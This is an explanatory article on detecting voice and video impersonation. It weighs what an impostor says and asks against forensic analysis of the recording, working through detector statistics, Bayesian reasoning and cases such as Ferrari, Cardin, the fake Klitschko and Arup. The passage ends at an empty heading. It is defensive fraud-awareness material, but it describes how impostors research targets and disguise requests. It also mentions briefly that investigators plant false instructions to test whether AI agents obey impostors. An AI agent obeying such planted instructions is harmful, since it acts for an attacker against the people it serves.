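# Detecting impersonation by what is said and asked, compared with forensic analysis of the recording

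## Checking the recording and checking what is said

Impersonation means posing as a particular real person or organisation to win trust the impostor would not otherwise get. Much of it needs no special technology. In business email compromise, for example, a criminal writes as an executive, colleague or supplier to obtain a payment or data. AI has also made convincing fake faces and voices cheap to produce. A deepfake is audio, image or video made with AI that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. The definition in the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission publishes as *Article 3*, also covers fake objects, places and events, but only the part about people concerns impersonation.

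*Detecting Deepfake Talking Heads from Facial Biometric Anomalies* (2025) describes several kinds of video deepfake. A face swap puts one person's face over another's in existing footage. A lip-sync deepfake alters only the mouth, to match a new voice track. An avatar deepfake animates a single picture of someone with another person's head movements and expressions.

A voice clone is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026) describes two techniques that can produce one. In text-to-speech, software reads typed words aloud, and current systems can copy a target's voice from a small sample. In voice conversion, someone speaks and software generates the same utterance in the target's voice. Either way, the impostor supplies the words, so they may be words the real person would not have said, even if the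 voice is flawless.

### One call, three checks

Suppose Ana, who runs the payroll at a building firm, gets a phone call in the voice of Martin, the managing director. He says that he is at the airport, that he is locked out of his work account, and that he needs the tax forms of all sixty employees sent to his private email address within half an hour.

Ana could record the call and run it through software that looks for traces of synthesis. This is signal forensics, which means judging whether a recording is fake from its pixels, sound or timing, without regard to what is said. She could also wonder why a managing director wants sixty tax forms. That request is a content cue, a reason for suspicion in what is said or asked. Or she could hang up and ring Martin on the number in the firm's directory. This is a channel check, which means confirming identity by another route.

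Signal forensics tests whether a machine made the sound, but Ana wants to know whether the caller is Martin. A gifted human mimic would pass the test because the speech is human, and a synthetic voice can belong to an honest caller. King traces the term "voice cloning" to work that gave synthetic voices to people with motor neurone disease, and also points out that ordinary internet calls may pass through the same kind of neural audio compression that speech generators use. Content cues come closer to answering Ana's question, but the real Martin might make a strange request on a bad day. The channel check comes closest, but it takes time and works only if Ana has a number that the caller did not supply and Martin picks up.

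Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) similarly distinguish media evidence from interaction evidence in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*. Their interaction evidence includes both callbacks and oddities in the conversation. It is better to separate the two, since a callback works even when the impostor's words are perfect. They also treat the outcome separately. An alarm helps only if it comes before the target acts, and they call the time between the two the decision margin. If the software correctly flags Ana's call an hour after she has sent the forms, the fraud has still succeeded.

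Ana can also ask a verification question, which the real person could answer and an impostor probably could not. This lets her get a content cue on demand, without leaving the call. Official advice tends to mix all of these methods. The FBI's public warning *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) recommends checking for distorted hands and for lag in voice calls, listening to word choice, weighing the plausibility of a request, calling back on an independently found number, and agreeing on a secret word with relatives.

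### Five kinds of content cue

Ana's call could go wrong for the impostor in any of these ways:

- The request: Martin asks for sixty tax forms, and he has never asked payroll for one.
- The position taken: he calls the firm's data rules a nuisance, though he wrote them and defends them at every staff meeting.
- The knowledge shown: he asks after the payroll manager, who left in spring and at whose farewell he gave the speech.
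- The manner of speaking or writing: he says "Ms Novak" to a woman he has called Ana for ten years.
- The fit with circumstances: he is calling from the airport on a day when he is chairing a meeting upstairs.

Pressure to hurry or keep quiet counts as part of the request, because it is part of how the caller makes it. Listeners need different knowledge to notice different cues. A temp in her first week could find the request odd if she knew the firm's procedures, but she wouldn't know Martin well enough to notice that his tone or opinions were wrong.

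Manner is hard to classify because a listener notices it along with the words, but a computer can measure it without understanding them. *Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes* (2022) gives the example of Barack Obama, who tends to tilt his head upwards when he smiles and downwards when he frowns. *Detecting Deep-Fake Videos from Appearance and Behavior* (2020) describes a way to measure such habits. For each frame of a ten-second clip, software records 18 facial movements and the rotation of the head about two axes. It then calculates how closely each pair of these 20 measurements rises and falls together, which gives 190 correlations for the clip. A program that has learned one person's usual pattern can flag a clip that does not fit it. A similar method can be used on writing, by counting favourite words, greetings and sentence lengths.

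Manner therefore lies between signal and content. A program that analyzes manner ignores meaning, as signal forensics does, but like a content cue it provides evidence about whether this particular person behaves this way. It needs genuine recordings of that person for comparison. If it works well, that is not evidence that Ana would notice a strange request or that software can tell a cloned voice from a real one by sound.

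### How a signal detector works

According to King, all current detectors of fake speech consist of a feature extractor followed by a classifier. A computer stores a recording as a series of numbers, thousands for every second of sound. The extractor measures properties of this series, and these measurements are called features. A feature might be the energy in each band of frequencies, or stretches of absolute digital silence, which a microphone in a real room does not produce. For pictures and video, NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview by the US standards agency, lists features such as the noise pattern that a camera's sensor leaves, reflections that do not match between the two eyes, and implausible blinking. Engineers design some features by hand and take others from large neural networks that have already learned the general structure of speech or images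 from huge collections.

The features go to a classifier, a program trained on many recordings known to be genuine or fake. Training adjusts the program until its output separates the two groups, and it will use any difference between them, including accidental ones. If the fakes in the collection happen to be louder, the classifier may learn to detect loudness. Some developers try to depend less on known fakes by training the classifier to accept only a narrow range of speech as genuine and treat everything else as suspect.

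The classifier gives a new recording a score, such as 0.83 on a scale of suspicion from 0 to 1. *A Comparative Study on Proactive and Passive Detection of Deepfake Speech* (2025) explicitly separates this scoring from the next step, which compares the score with a threshold and labels the recording real or fake. Someone has to choose the threshold, and a lower one catches more fakes but also flags more genuine recordings. King considers it a fundamental difficulty that every detector will label some genuine speech as fake.

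Neither a positive nor a negative result from a detector settles much on its own. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* that a positive result reveals little about a picture's source or the intent behind it, and that a negative result does not rule out a fake made by a generator new to the detector.

Both people and software can check either the recording or what is said. Ana may hear a metallic ring in the voice, and software can read a transcript. NIST includes mutually contradictory statements among the features that an automatic detector can use.

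### Hits, misses and false alarms

Imagine a detector that catches 90% of fake calls and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. It screens 100,000 calls, of which 500 are fake, so the base rate (the share of fakes) is 0.5%.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake calls | 450 hits | 50 misses | 500 |
| Genuine calls | 995 false alarms | 98,505 correct passes | 99,500 |
| All calls | 1,445 | 98,555 | 100,000 |

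Accuracy is the share of all calls that the detector labels correctly, which here is 450 plus 98,505 out of 100,000, or just under 99%. But only 450 of the 1,445 alarms are right, about 31%, so a call that triggers an alarm is still more likely to be genuine than fake. Accuracy is a poor guide here because nearly all the calls are genuine. A broken detector that never raised an alarm would have a higher accuracy than the working one, at 99.5%.

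The share of alarms that are right, which statisticians call precision or positive predictive value, follows from three quantities. With base rate π, hit rate h and false-alarm rate f, it is

πh / (πh + (1 − π)f).

With the numbers above, that is 0.0045 / (0.0045 + 0.00995), or 0.31. For the same example with a base rate of 1%, Jia and colleagues get about 48%. Ho and colleagues apply the arithmetic to a whole defence rather than just a detector. They get 8.3% when one interaction in a thousand is an attack, and 0.9% for the same defence when it is one in ten thousand. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*, published in 2020, suggested that fewer than one video in a million might be a deepfake in realistic collections. At one in a million, a detector with the error rates above would produce about 11,000 false alarms for every fake it found.

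The base rate depends on which messages one checks. Few calls to a firm are fake, but the share is probably higher among calls that ask payroll for confidential files, and Ho and colleagues recommend concentrating checks on such moments for this reason. The acceptable number of false alarms also depends on what an alarm triggers. Ana's firm may happily accept ten false alarms for each real one if each leads to a two-minute callback before sixty tax forms are sent, but probably not if each blocks a call.

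Tests of detectors often report two other measures. The first, the AUC (area under the curve), does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine recording. Suppose three fakes score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four genuine recordings score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The fake scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

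The equal error rate is a detector's error rate at the threshold where it misses the same share of fakes as it wrongly flags of genuine recordings. If no threshold makes the two shares exactly equal, testers use the one that brings them closest and average the two, as in the formula given in *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (2025). A lower rate is better. *AUDDT* (2025), a toolkit for comparing speech detectors, objects that testers find this threshold afterwards, separately for each collection and using the correct answers, whereas anyone who deploys a detector must fix one threshold in advance. The equal error rate therefore tends to make detectors look better than they would be in use.

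Neither AUC nor the equal error rate depends on the base rate, so they are convenient for comparing detectors but nearly useless for judging how likely an alarm is to be correct. On the 100,000 calls in the table, an equal error rate of 10% would mean 9,950 false alarms alongside the same 450 hits. A more practical figure, also on NIST's list, is the hit rate a detector achieves when its false-alarm rate is held at a fixed low level.

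The same arithmetic applies to content cues. If one genuine call in a hundred strikes Ana as odd, she has a false-alarm rate of 1%, and when fakes are rare, most of her suspicions will be false alarms, just as most of the software's alerts are. How much a cue should worry her depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often it appears in fake messages than in genuine ones.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

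Reports of actual frauds and political hoaxes are useful because a real impostor tried to fool a real target. One good report is enough to prove that a cue can expose an impostor, but even many reports can't provide a hit rate, because nobody counts the calls in which the target complied despite the same cue, or the genuine calls that seemed just as odd. Such reports also lack full transcripts, as Ho and colleagues note, so a reader often depends on what the target remembers noticing.

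Experiments with people can supply those counts, because the researcher knows which items are fake. The researcher can also change one thing at a time, for instance by keeping the voice and altering the request, to test whether the request caused the suspicion. Some people would refuse a strange request without any warning or training, so a comparison group is needed to separate those refusals from the ones a defence produces. The main weakness of these experiments is that they are unrealistic. Participants who know that the study is about fakes may listen harder than Ana would on a busy afternoon, and making half the items fake sets a base rate that no payroll office faces.

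Tests of automatic detectors give exact error rates on a fixed collection of recordings. Those rates apply to the generators, microphones and phone lines in that collection and may not hold for others. The tests also don't measure how people respond to an alarm. Records from filters that companies run on live email, calls and payments reflect the true base rate of fakes, but their labels are doubtful. A company learns only about the fakes that its filter stopped or that later cost somebody money, so it counts the fakes nobody noticed as genuine.

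Similar questions arise about whether an online service runs the AI model it claims to run, and whether an AI agent (a system that takes actions such as sending email) is obeying an impostor. Investigators testing these systems know the truth because they chose the model or planted the false instruction, and they can repeat a trial thousands of times. But they also designed the deception, and a real attacker could try a different one.

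## Why an impostor's words should give them away, and why they might not

Ana may have two reasons to doubt a call, an odd request and an alarm from detection software. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines them:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the content cue × likelihood ratio of the signal cue.

Odds are the probability that a message is fake divided by the probability that it is genuine. The prior odds come from the base rate, and the posterior odds also reflect both cues.

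In an invented example, one payment request in 1,000 is fake, so the prior odds of a fake are 1 to 999. An odd feature, such as a plea for secrecy, appears in 60% of fake requests and 1% of genuine ones. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 60, which raises the odds to 60 to 999, or a probability of about 6%. If the voice is then flagged by a detector that catches 80% of fake voices and wrongly flags 10% of genuine ones, the detector's likelihood ratio of 8 raises the odds to 480 to 999, or a probability of about 32%.

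If the detector had given no alert, the probability that the call was fake would have fallen from 6% to 1.3%. The detector gives no alert on 20% of fakes and 90% of genuine calls, a ratio of 0.22.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the cues are independent given whether the request is genuine. The detector must flag odd requests at the same rate as other requests, both among fakes and among genuine requests. This can easily fail. Martin's genuine requests may be odd mostly when he is travelling and calling over bad lines that cause false alarms. If the detector wrongly flags 30% of odd genuine calls instead of 10%, its ratio for odd calls is 2.7, and the final probability is 14% instead of 32%.

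When a person judges both the words and the recording, doubts about one can affect their judgment of the other. Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025), in *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?*, found that viewers of implausible deepfakes also faulted the footage, although it came from the same source video as a plausible one. So if Ana reports that the request was strange and the voice sounded metallic, the strange request may have affected how she heard the voice, and the two observations may not be separate evidence.

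### When a callback is worth making

Suppose a callback costs $20 in staff time and always exposes a fraud, and a $1 million payment is lost if the request is fake. The call is worth making whenever the probability of fraud is above 20 in 1,000,000, or 1 in 50,000. The base rate of 1 in 1,000 is fifty times higher than that, so the call is worth making even before Ana has noticed anything.

The same calculation gives the smallest payment that justifies a $20 call:

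| What Ana knows | Probability of fraud | Smallest payment worth a call |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing odd, detector silent | 0.009% | about $223,000 |
| Only the base rate | 0.1% | $20,000 |
| Odd feature | 6% | about $350 |
| Odd feature and alarm | 32% | about $60 |

For $1 million, Ana should call back even if the request seems normal and the software flags nothing, so it would be a mistake to tell her to call back only "if in doubt". Cues affect the decision only for smaller payments. If callbacks exposed only half of all frauds, the amounts in the last column would double, but the highest would still be well below $1 million.

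### Suspicion needs a trigger

Ana can use the formula only once she wonders whether the call is fake, and she may never wonder. According to truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine published in 2014, people believe what others tell them, without even thinking of deception, until something triggers suspicion. Levine considers this sensible, because most people are honest most of the time and communication could not function if listeners doubted everything. But a liar who triggers no suspicion usually succeeds. According to Levine's *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (2021), accuracy at spotting lies as they happen approaches zero when no researcher has raised the subject of deception.

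A content cue that clashes with what the listener already believes can be a trigger that ends the default, but only if the listener notices it. Suppose Ana notices only a quarter of odd features, whether the request is fake or genuine. She then notices an odd feature in 15% of fakes and 0.25% of genuine requests. The likelihood ratio is still 60, so her suspicions are as well founded as before, but 85% of the frauds now get past her.

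The main rival account is the psychologist Street's adaptive-lie-detector theory. *Response* (Stel and van Dijk, 2021) summarises it as the view that people use reliable cues when they have them and otherwise make an educated guess, based on the fact that most communication is honest. In terms of the formula, Street's listener relies on the prior odds when reliable cues are missing, whereas Levine's listener has not started the calculation. Both theories predict that Ana will believe a well-scripted call, but they seem to differ on what would help her. If Street is right, learning that fraud is common among payroll requests should make her more doubtful of each one, but if Levine is right, this knowledge would help only if something reminded her of it during the call.

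Neither theory supports telling staff to distrust everyone. Stel and van Dijk report that participants they had made distrustful became worse at judging lies and truths. Levine recommends being suspicious only where deception is common or especially harmful.

Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, also advises interviewers to ignore nervousness, eye contact and the like and to attend to the meaning of what people say. Levine reserves the word "cue" for behaviour that one can count or time, so what Ana notices in Martin's request would not be a cue. The reason for the distinction is that the plausibility of a statement depends on what the listener knows, and changes as the listener learns more. If Ana heard this morning that the auditors want to see everyone's tax forms, Martin's request is hardly odd. The ratio of 60 therefore describes a request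 as a particular listener hears it. Levine's advice to investigate before interviewing would help, but it is difficult to follow when an impostor allows only half an hour.

### One inconsistency among many details

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, based its Semantic Forensics programme on the idea that fakes contain mistakes of meaning. DARPA (2019) reasoned that purely statistical detection could not keep up with the software that makes fakes, but that this software learns from examples and is prone to semantic errors. The programme page, *SemaFor*, gives the example of a generated face with mismatched earrings. DARPA argues that with enough different checks, a forger would have to get every semantic detail right, because a defender would need to find only one inconsistency, "or a very few".

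Earrings are part of the picture, not the conversation, so the example is closer to signal forensics than to Ana's problem, but the same reasoning applies to both. An impostor playing Martin has to know what Martin calls Ana, where he is today and who left in the spring, and a mistake about any of these could end the fraud.

However, genuine messages contain mistakes too. People forget names, mix up dates and sometimes wear odd earrings. Levine, who is dyslexic, mentions transposing things, which only a listener who asked or knew Levine well would interpret correctly. Suppose a long conversation contains 50 details that Ana can check, and that each is wrong with a probability of 10% if the caller is an impostor and 1% if he is Martin. If the errors are independent, the result depends heavily on how many she requires before she raises an alarm:

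| Errors required | Fakes flagged | Genuine calls flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 39.5% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 96.6% | 8.9% | 11 |
| 3 | 88.8% | 1.4% | 64 |

If Ana raises an alarm after a single inconsistency, she catches nearly every impostor but also accuses the real Martin in two calls out of five. If she waits for three, she still catches most impostors, and an alarm is much stronger evidence that the caller is fake. So DARPA's argument is much stronger for "a very few" inconsistencies than for "one".

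The figures overstate the checker's accuracy in some ways. Errors in genuine messages tend to cluster, because a caller who is tired and in a hurry will get several things wrong at once. The impostor can also choose to say little, and in a message with only five checkable details, requiring three errors would catch fewer than 1% of fakes.

The impostor also does not have to get every detail right, only the ones that the target can check. *Detection and Amelioration of Social Engineering Vulnerability in Contingency Table Data* (2023) describes how attackers research a target's background, then choose a pretext that fits what they can assume the target believes. Its main claim is that attackers can also infer missing facts from the context of the facts they have found. Someone who knows that a building firm has sixty employees can guess that it has a payroll office and an outside accountant.

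DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025) announced an agreement with the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the non-profit UL Research Institutes, to continue research into detecting AI-generated media and tracing its origin. In a related series of public challenges, entrants build models that can tell authentic images from synthetic ones. Ana could not use such a model to judge whether a request fits Martin.

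### Judging a recording by what else people know

A viewer who sees a video of a president surrendering, but finds no newspaper reporting the surrender, has good reason to doubt the video however real it looks. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, argues that people have always depended on this kind of social knowledge. On this view, photographs and videos deserve trust when the people who make and publish them follow norms of accuracy and face consequences for breaking them. The philosopher Sandy Goldberg calls such trust diffuse because it depends on a whole practice rather than on one identifiable person. Goldberg gives the example of someone thinking "if that were true, I would have heard about it by now".

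Much of Habgood-Coote's evidence is historical. William Mumler used multiple exposures to make photographs of supposed ghosts, and after his trial in 1869 a New York newspaper asked who could trust a photograph from then on. Two years later the Paris photographer Eugène Appert faked pictures of atrocities by the Paris Commune, the city's short-lived revolutionary government. He posed actors, replaced their heads with those of real communards and pasted the figures onto street scenes. Newspapers in Europe and the United States also routinely altered photographs. Trust improved when press photographers made accuracy part of their professional identity and used "faker" as an insult, although cameras were no harder to misuse than before.

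Habgood-Coote is replying in part to the philosopher Regina Rini, who argued in 2020 that video lets people check what others say without having to trust anyone, and that deepfakes threaten to end this. Habgood-Coote answers that viewers depended on other people all along, so deepfakes make an imperfect practice less reliable without changing its nature. Don Fallis, in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), also considers deepfakes a serious threat to knowledge, but worries that videos will carry less information than before. Habgood-Coote regards that as a difference of degree, so the two disagree largely about how big the loss is, and a philosophical argument can't settle that.

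The history shows that societies coped with faked pictures, but not that individual viewers spotted them. A historian in the 1930s recognised that the scenes in Appert's montages were not genuine, but mistook the montages for real photographs of staged events. Habgood-Coote describes most deepfakes as clumsy, and good ones as needing many images and much skill. That description is now dated, since current systems can copy a voice from a small sample. This does not undermine the argument about social knowledge, which never relied on visible flaws. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, similarly argues that a fake's believability does not depend only on its technical quality.

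Social knowledge is most useful for public statements, because reporters, opponents and the supposed speaker can all contradict a fake. Ana's call is private, so she would not expect to have heard about it from anyone else. The nearest equivalent she has is knowledge of how the firm usually works. If the accountant normally requests sixty tax forms in writing, the lack of a written request is a reason to doubt the call, just as the newspapers' silence is a reason to doubt the president's supposed statement.

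### The request an impostor cannot avoid

A fraudster must eventually ask for what they want, however good their voice and background research. Kim, Song and colleagues (2019) built a detector on this premise in *Scam Detection Assistant*. They reason that to succeed, an attacker must either ask a question whose answer is private or command the target to do something forbidden.

Their software takes the text of a conversation and picks out the questions and commands. It reduces each command to a verb and its object, so that "Please reset the router" becomes "reset, router", and looks for the pair on a blacklist. It checks questions against a database of private facts. To build the database, the researchers went through phishing emails and counted a question as private if they could not find its answer with Google. Because the software uses only the text, even a perfect voice clone would not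 help an impostor get past it.

*Detecting Asks in SE attacks* (2020) similarly divides what attackers want from a target into things to give and actions to perform. SE stands for social engineering, the manipulation of people to obtain money, information or access. The paper also points out that a request opens an exchange in which both sides are under a social obligation to respond, so the target can use that obligation to get information from the attacker. Ana does this when she answers Martin's request with a verification question.

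A request that an impostor cannot avoid making need not be suspicious. Kim and colleagues assume that the speaker is a stranger, and acknowledge that a close friend may ask for things that a stranger may not. An impostor exploits this difference. "Send me the file" might be forbidden from an unknown caller and routine from a managing director, so applying the blacklist would require knowing who is speaking, which is what Ana is trying to find out.

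Some frauds also split the request into pieces that each seem harmless. Kim and colleagues note that an attacker may want only a colleague's name, to use in a larger attack later. A caller asking who handles supplier payments sounds like many ordinary callers. A fake speech posted online may not ask viewers for anything.

Other frauds imitate ordinary business. A criminal posing as a supplier sends an invoice for work the supplier has done, for the expected amount, with a note that the supplier has changed banks. Suppliers do change banks, so a clerk might not find this strange. But the criminal has to include a new account number, or the money would go to the real supplier. If a change of account appears in nearly every fraud of this type and in one genuine invoice in 200, its likelihood ratio is almost 200. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the probability of fraud would be about 17%, higher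 than for the plea for secrecy.

The argument therefore supports fixed rules better than it predicts what people will notice. A firm that calls back about every change of account, on a number it already had, does not rely on anyone feeling suspicious. But the rule covers only requests the firm has thought of, and Ana's firm may not have thought of tax forms.

### Better voices and better scripts

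People often argue for relying on content because they expect flaws in the signal to disappear. Each new generator may remove traces that detectors use, and DARPA notes that forgers can often fool detectors of statistical fingerprints with limited additional resources. If the detector in the payment example caught only 10% of fakes while still flagging 10% of genuine calls, its likelihood ratio would be 1, and an alarm would give Ana no reason to think the call was more likely to be fake.

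Language models weaken this argument because they also improve the script. They correct the spelling and grammar mistakes that used to expose foreign criminals, and they can imitate Martin's greetings and turns of phrase if given some of his emails. They can also collect names, suppliers and travel plans from public pages. If better scripts reduced the share of fakes with an odd feature from 60% to 10%, the ratio would fall from 60 to 10, and the probability of fraud after noticing one would fall from 6% to 1%.

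Still, a criminal can improve a fake voice more easily than what it says. A better voice generator removes the same flaw for everyone who uses it, but criminals have to find facts like those about Martin again for each new target. Automation makes that research easier, but it can't find what nobody has recorded, such as a farewell speech that only the people in the room remember.

The purpose of a fraud is even harder to disguise. A language model may suggest a better reason for sending money to a new account, but the impostor still needs the money to go there. The impostor can make the request look more ordinary by asking for less, which reduces the profit, or by waiting until a real invoice is due, which slows the fraud. Content cues can therefore limit losses even when nobody notices them.

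Genuine messages are changing too. If Martin lets a language model draft his emails, he may start to write "Ms Novak" and send polished paragraphs where Ana expects two clipped lines. If 5% of genuine requests had an odd feature instead of 1%, the content cue's ratio would drop from 60 to 12, even if the fakes did not improve.

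## Fraud and political cases: what exposed the impostor and what did not

### Ferrari and the recommended book

In July 2024 somebody tried to defraud Ferrari, the Italian carmaker, by posing as its chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The attempt began with WhatsApp messages to a Ferrari executive, according to *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (Lepido, 2024). The messages mentioned a big acquisition, told him to be ready to sign a non-disclosure agreement and asked for the utmost discretion. They did not come from Vigna's usual business number, and the profile picture showed Vigna but was new. An unfamiliar number is a channel cue, a reason for suspicion that comes from how a message arrives.

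A phone call followed, in a voice with a convincing southern Italian accent. The caller said he was using a strange number because he needed to discuss something confidential. He said the deal might run into trouble connected with China and required a currency hedge, a trade that protects against changes in exchange rates. The executive started to have doubts, and grew more suspicious when he noticed slight mechanical intonations in the voice. He apologised, said he needed to identify the caller, and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier. The call ended abruptly.

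The executive apparently doubted the story before he doubted the voice. Like the viewers Hameleers and colleagues studied, he may have noticed a flaw in the recording partly because the request had put him on guard, and he might have missed it in an ordinary call. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO* gives a shorter version that omits the currency hedge and places the odd tone just before the question. Anyone who read only that version would probably conclude that he detected the fraud from the sound of the voice.

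The verification question was good because the answer was recent and private, so an impostor could not have found it even by reading every interview with Vigna. The real Vigna might also have forgotten the title, but he would have been unlikely to hang up, so hanging up was better evidence of an impostor than a wrong answer would have been. Calling Vigna back on his usual number would have exposed the impostor equally well.

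### Politicians who grew suspicious on video calls

Ben Cardin, who chaired the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, had a similar experience in September 2024, except that he noticed nothing wrong with the face or voice. Stars and Stripes (2024) reports that someone posing as Dmytro Kuleba, Ukraine's former foreign minister, emailed him to arrange a Zoom call. Cardin had met the real Kuleba. The caller looked and sounded as Kuleba had in the past, according to a notice from the Senate's security office quoted by SecurityWeek.

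The caller then asked whether Cardin supported firing long-range missiles into Russian territory, and added, "I need to know your answer." He went on to ask politically charged questions about the coming US election. Cardin and his staff ended the call and contacted the State Department, which verified that the man was not Kuleba.

Ukraine was publicly asking its allies for permission to fire such missiles at the time, so the subject suited Kuleba. But the bluntness was out of character, and a Ukrainian diplomat has little to gain by drawing a senator into a discussion of American candidates. The security office thought the impostor was probably trying to bait Cardin into commenting on one. If so, he could not have left out the questions that gave him away, because they were the purpose of the call. The State Department's check came after Cardin had hung up, so it only confirmed the suspicion.

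Punchbowl News reports that the participants found the questions bizarre, and that its sources thought AI had probably recreated Kuleba's voice. Stars and Stripes also describes the use of a deepfake only as probable. Cardin's experience is good evidence that what an impostor says can expose them even when their face and voice seem right to someone who knows the real person. It isn't evidence about forensic software, because Cardin and his staff relied on their own eyes and ears.

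In June 2022, several European mayors had video calls with an impostor posing as Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv. Fortune (2022) reports that Michael Ludwig, the mayor of Vienna, was so convinced that he announced the conversation in a tweet and a press release, with photographs.

Franziska Giffey, the mayor of Berlin, had her call on 24 June, two days after Ludwig's. Her spokesperson told DW (*Vitali Klitschko fake tricks Berlin mayor*, 2022) that the first 15 minutes were completely unremarkable, with questions about how many Ukrainian refugees Berlin had and how it was coping. Accounts differ on what made her suspicious. Human Rights Watch (2022) reports that it was a request to send young Ukrainian men back to the war zone, while EUobserver's *Worse than 'deep fakes'* reports that it was a request to support a gay pride parade in wartime Kyiv. The caller may well have made both requests,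 in which case it is unclear which one made her doubt him.

During a break in the call, Giffey's office contacted the Ukrainian ambassador, who checked with officials in Kyiv and confirmed that the call was fake, according to the Washington Examiner's *European mayors fooled by deepfake of Kyiv Mayor Vitali Klitschko*. The odd request prompted this check, which was completed while the impostor could still have been waiting on the line.

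The mayors of Madrid and Budapest also cut their calls short. Gergely Karácsony of Budapest said he ended his because of "several strange, suspiciously provocative questions" (*Fake Kyiv Mayor video-called other Mayors across Europe*). The invitations to both cities came from email addresses spoofed to look like that of the Kyiv mayor's office.

The mayors' calls come closer to an experiment than most cases do, because the impostor presumably used much the same face and voice each time. Three mayors became suspicious and Ludwig, in Vienna, did not, but without transcripts it is hard to tell why. The impostor may have asked Ludwig milder questions, although Human Rights Watch's *Fake Video Calls Aim to Harm Ukraine Refugees* (2022) includes Vienna in its general description of calls in which he wanted refugees returned. If he did make that request in Vienna, it alerted Giffey but not Ludwig.

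### Was the false Klitschko a deepfake?

Berlin's government announced that the caller was "apparently" a deepfake, and Giffey called the technology a tool of modern warfare. Digital Watch's *European mayors fooled into calls with fake Kyiv mayor* reports that later investigations compared frames from the calls with the YouTube interview used as the source, and suggested that the false Klitschko might not have been a deepfake. Two Russian comedians claimed responsibility for the calls.

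The impostor may have cut up and replayed real footage from the interview while someone else spoke. In that case the face on the screen was Klitschko's own, and software that looks for AI-generated faces would have found nothing. Comparing the lips with the speech might still have revealed the trick, because the real Klitschko had been saying something else. The ambassador's check could not show whether this had happened, since officials in Kyiv knew only that their mayor was not on the call.

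Klitschko said afterwards that he needs no translator to speak German or English, which suggests that the impostor had used one. That would have been a content cue for any mayor who knew that Klitschko speaks German, but the mayors do not seem to have found it odd. An interpreter would also have helped the impostor, because people listening to one expect the voice to lag behind the lips.

Giffey's suspicion is equally good evidence that content cues are useful whether the impostor used AI or a video editor. But the case can't count as a success or a failure for deepfake detection until someone establishes which one the impostor used.

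### The false Susie Wiles

In May 2025 someone posing as Susie Wiles, President Trump's chief of staff, began texting and calling senators, governors and business leaders. SecurityWeek's *US Government Is Investigating Messages Impersonating Trump’s Chief of Staff, Susie Wiles* summarises the Wall Street Journal's account. The impostor seemed to have obtained the contacts on Wiles's personal phone, but the messages did not come from her number. Some people heard a voice like hers, which AI may have generated. Some recipients of the texts at first took them for official White House requests.

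The contact list probably made the impersonation much more convincing, because the messages went to people who might really hear from Wiles. Someone who expects an occasional text from the White House has less reason to worry about a new number, since officials change phones.

Recipients reportedly became suspicious when the supposed Wiles asked questions that the real one could have answered herself and, in one case, asked for a cash transfer. The target at Ferrari had to think of a test, whereas here the impostor's own questions revealed what they did not know. An impostor who wants information constantly faces this risk, because the real person may already know whatever they ask about. The risk depends on the listener, since a close ally of the president would realise that Wiles already had the answer, while a business leader who had met her twice might not.

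Some recipients also said that the messages did not sound like her. SecurityWeek reports this right after mentioning the text messages, so it probably refers to her way of writing, which would be a cue of manner. It could also mean that the voice was wrong, which would be a signal cue, since witnesses have no reason to distinguish the two.

### A video call that removed suspicion

In early 2024, an employee in Hong Kong of Arup, a British engineering firm, reportedly distrusted an email that asked for a secret transaction. A video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues dispelled the doubt, and the company lost HK$200 million, or about $25 million. Lepido, whose short account does not name the company, writes that the fraudsters had fabricated the chief financial officer and the other people on the call.

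In both the Arup and Ferrari cases, the first sign of fraud was what the impostor said or asked. The Ferrari executive then heard something slightly wrong in the voice, while the Arup employee saw and heard nothing wrong and was reassured. If people treat a flawless picture as proof of identity, an impostor can use one to overcome the suspicion raised by an odd request.

The employee's reassurance would have been justified if faking a colleague on video were nearly impossible. Suppose an odd email has raised the probability of fraud to 6%, as the plea for secrecy did in the earlier payment example, and a genuine chief financial officer always shows a familiar face. If only one fraudster in a thousand could show the same face, seeing it would lower the probability to about 0.006%. If half of them could, it would fall only to about 3%. The employee probably reasoned as though very few fraudsters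 could fake the face, which would have been sensible a few years earlier. Even then, a $25 million payment would have justified a $20 callback.

The presence of several colleagues also made the call more persuasive than it should have been. Their agreement would have been good evidence if each would have objected independently to a false instruction. But the same fraudsters had produced everyone else on the screen, so each colleague after the first added almost no evidence.

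### The false executive and the false lawyer

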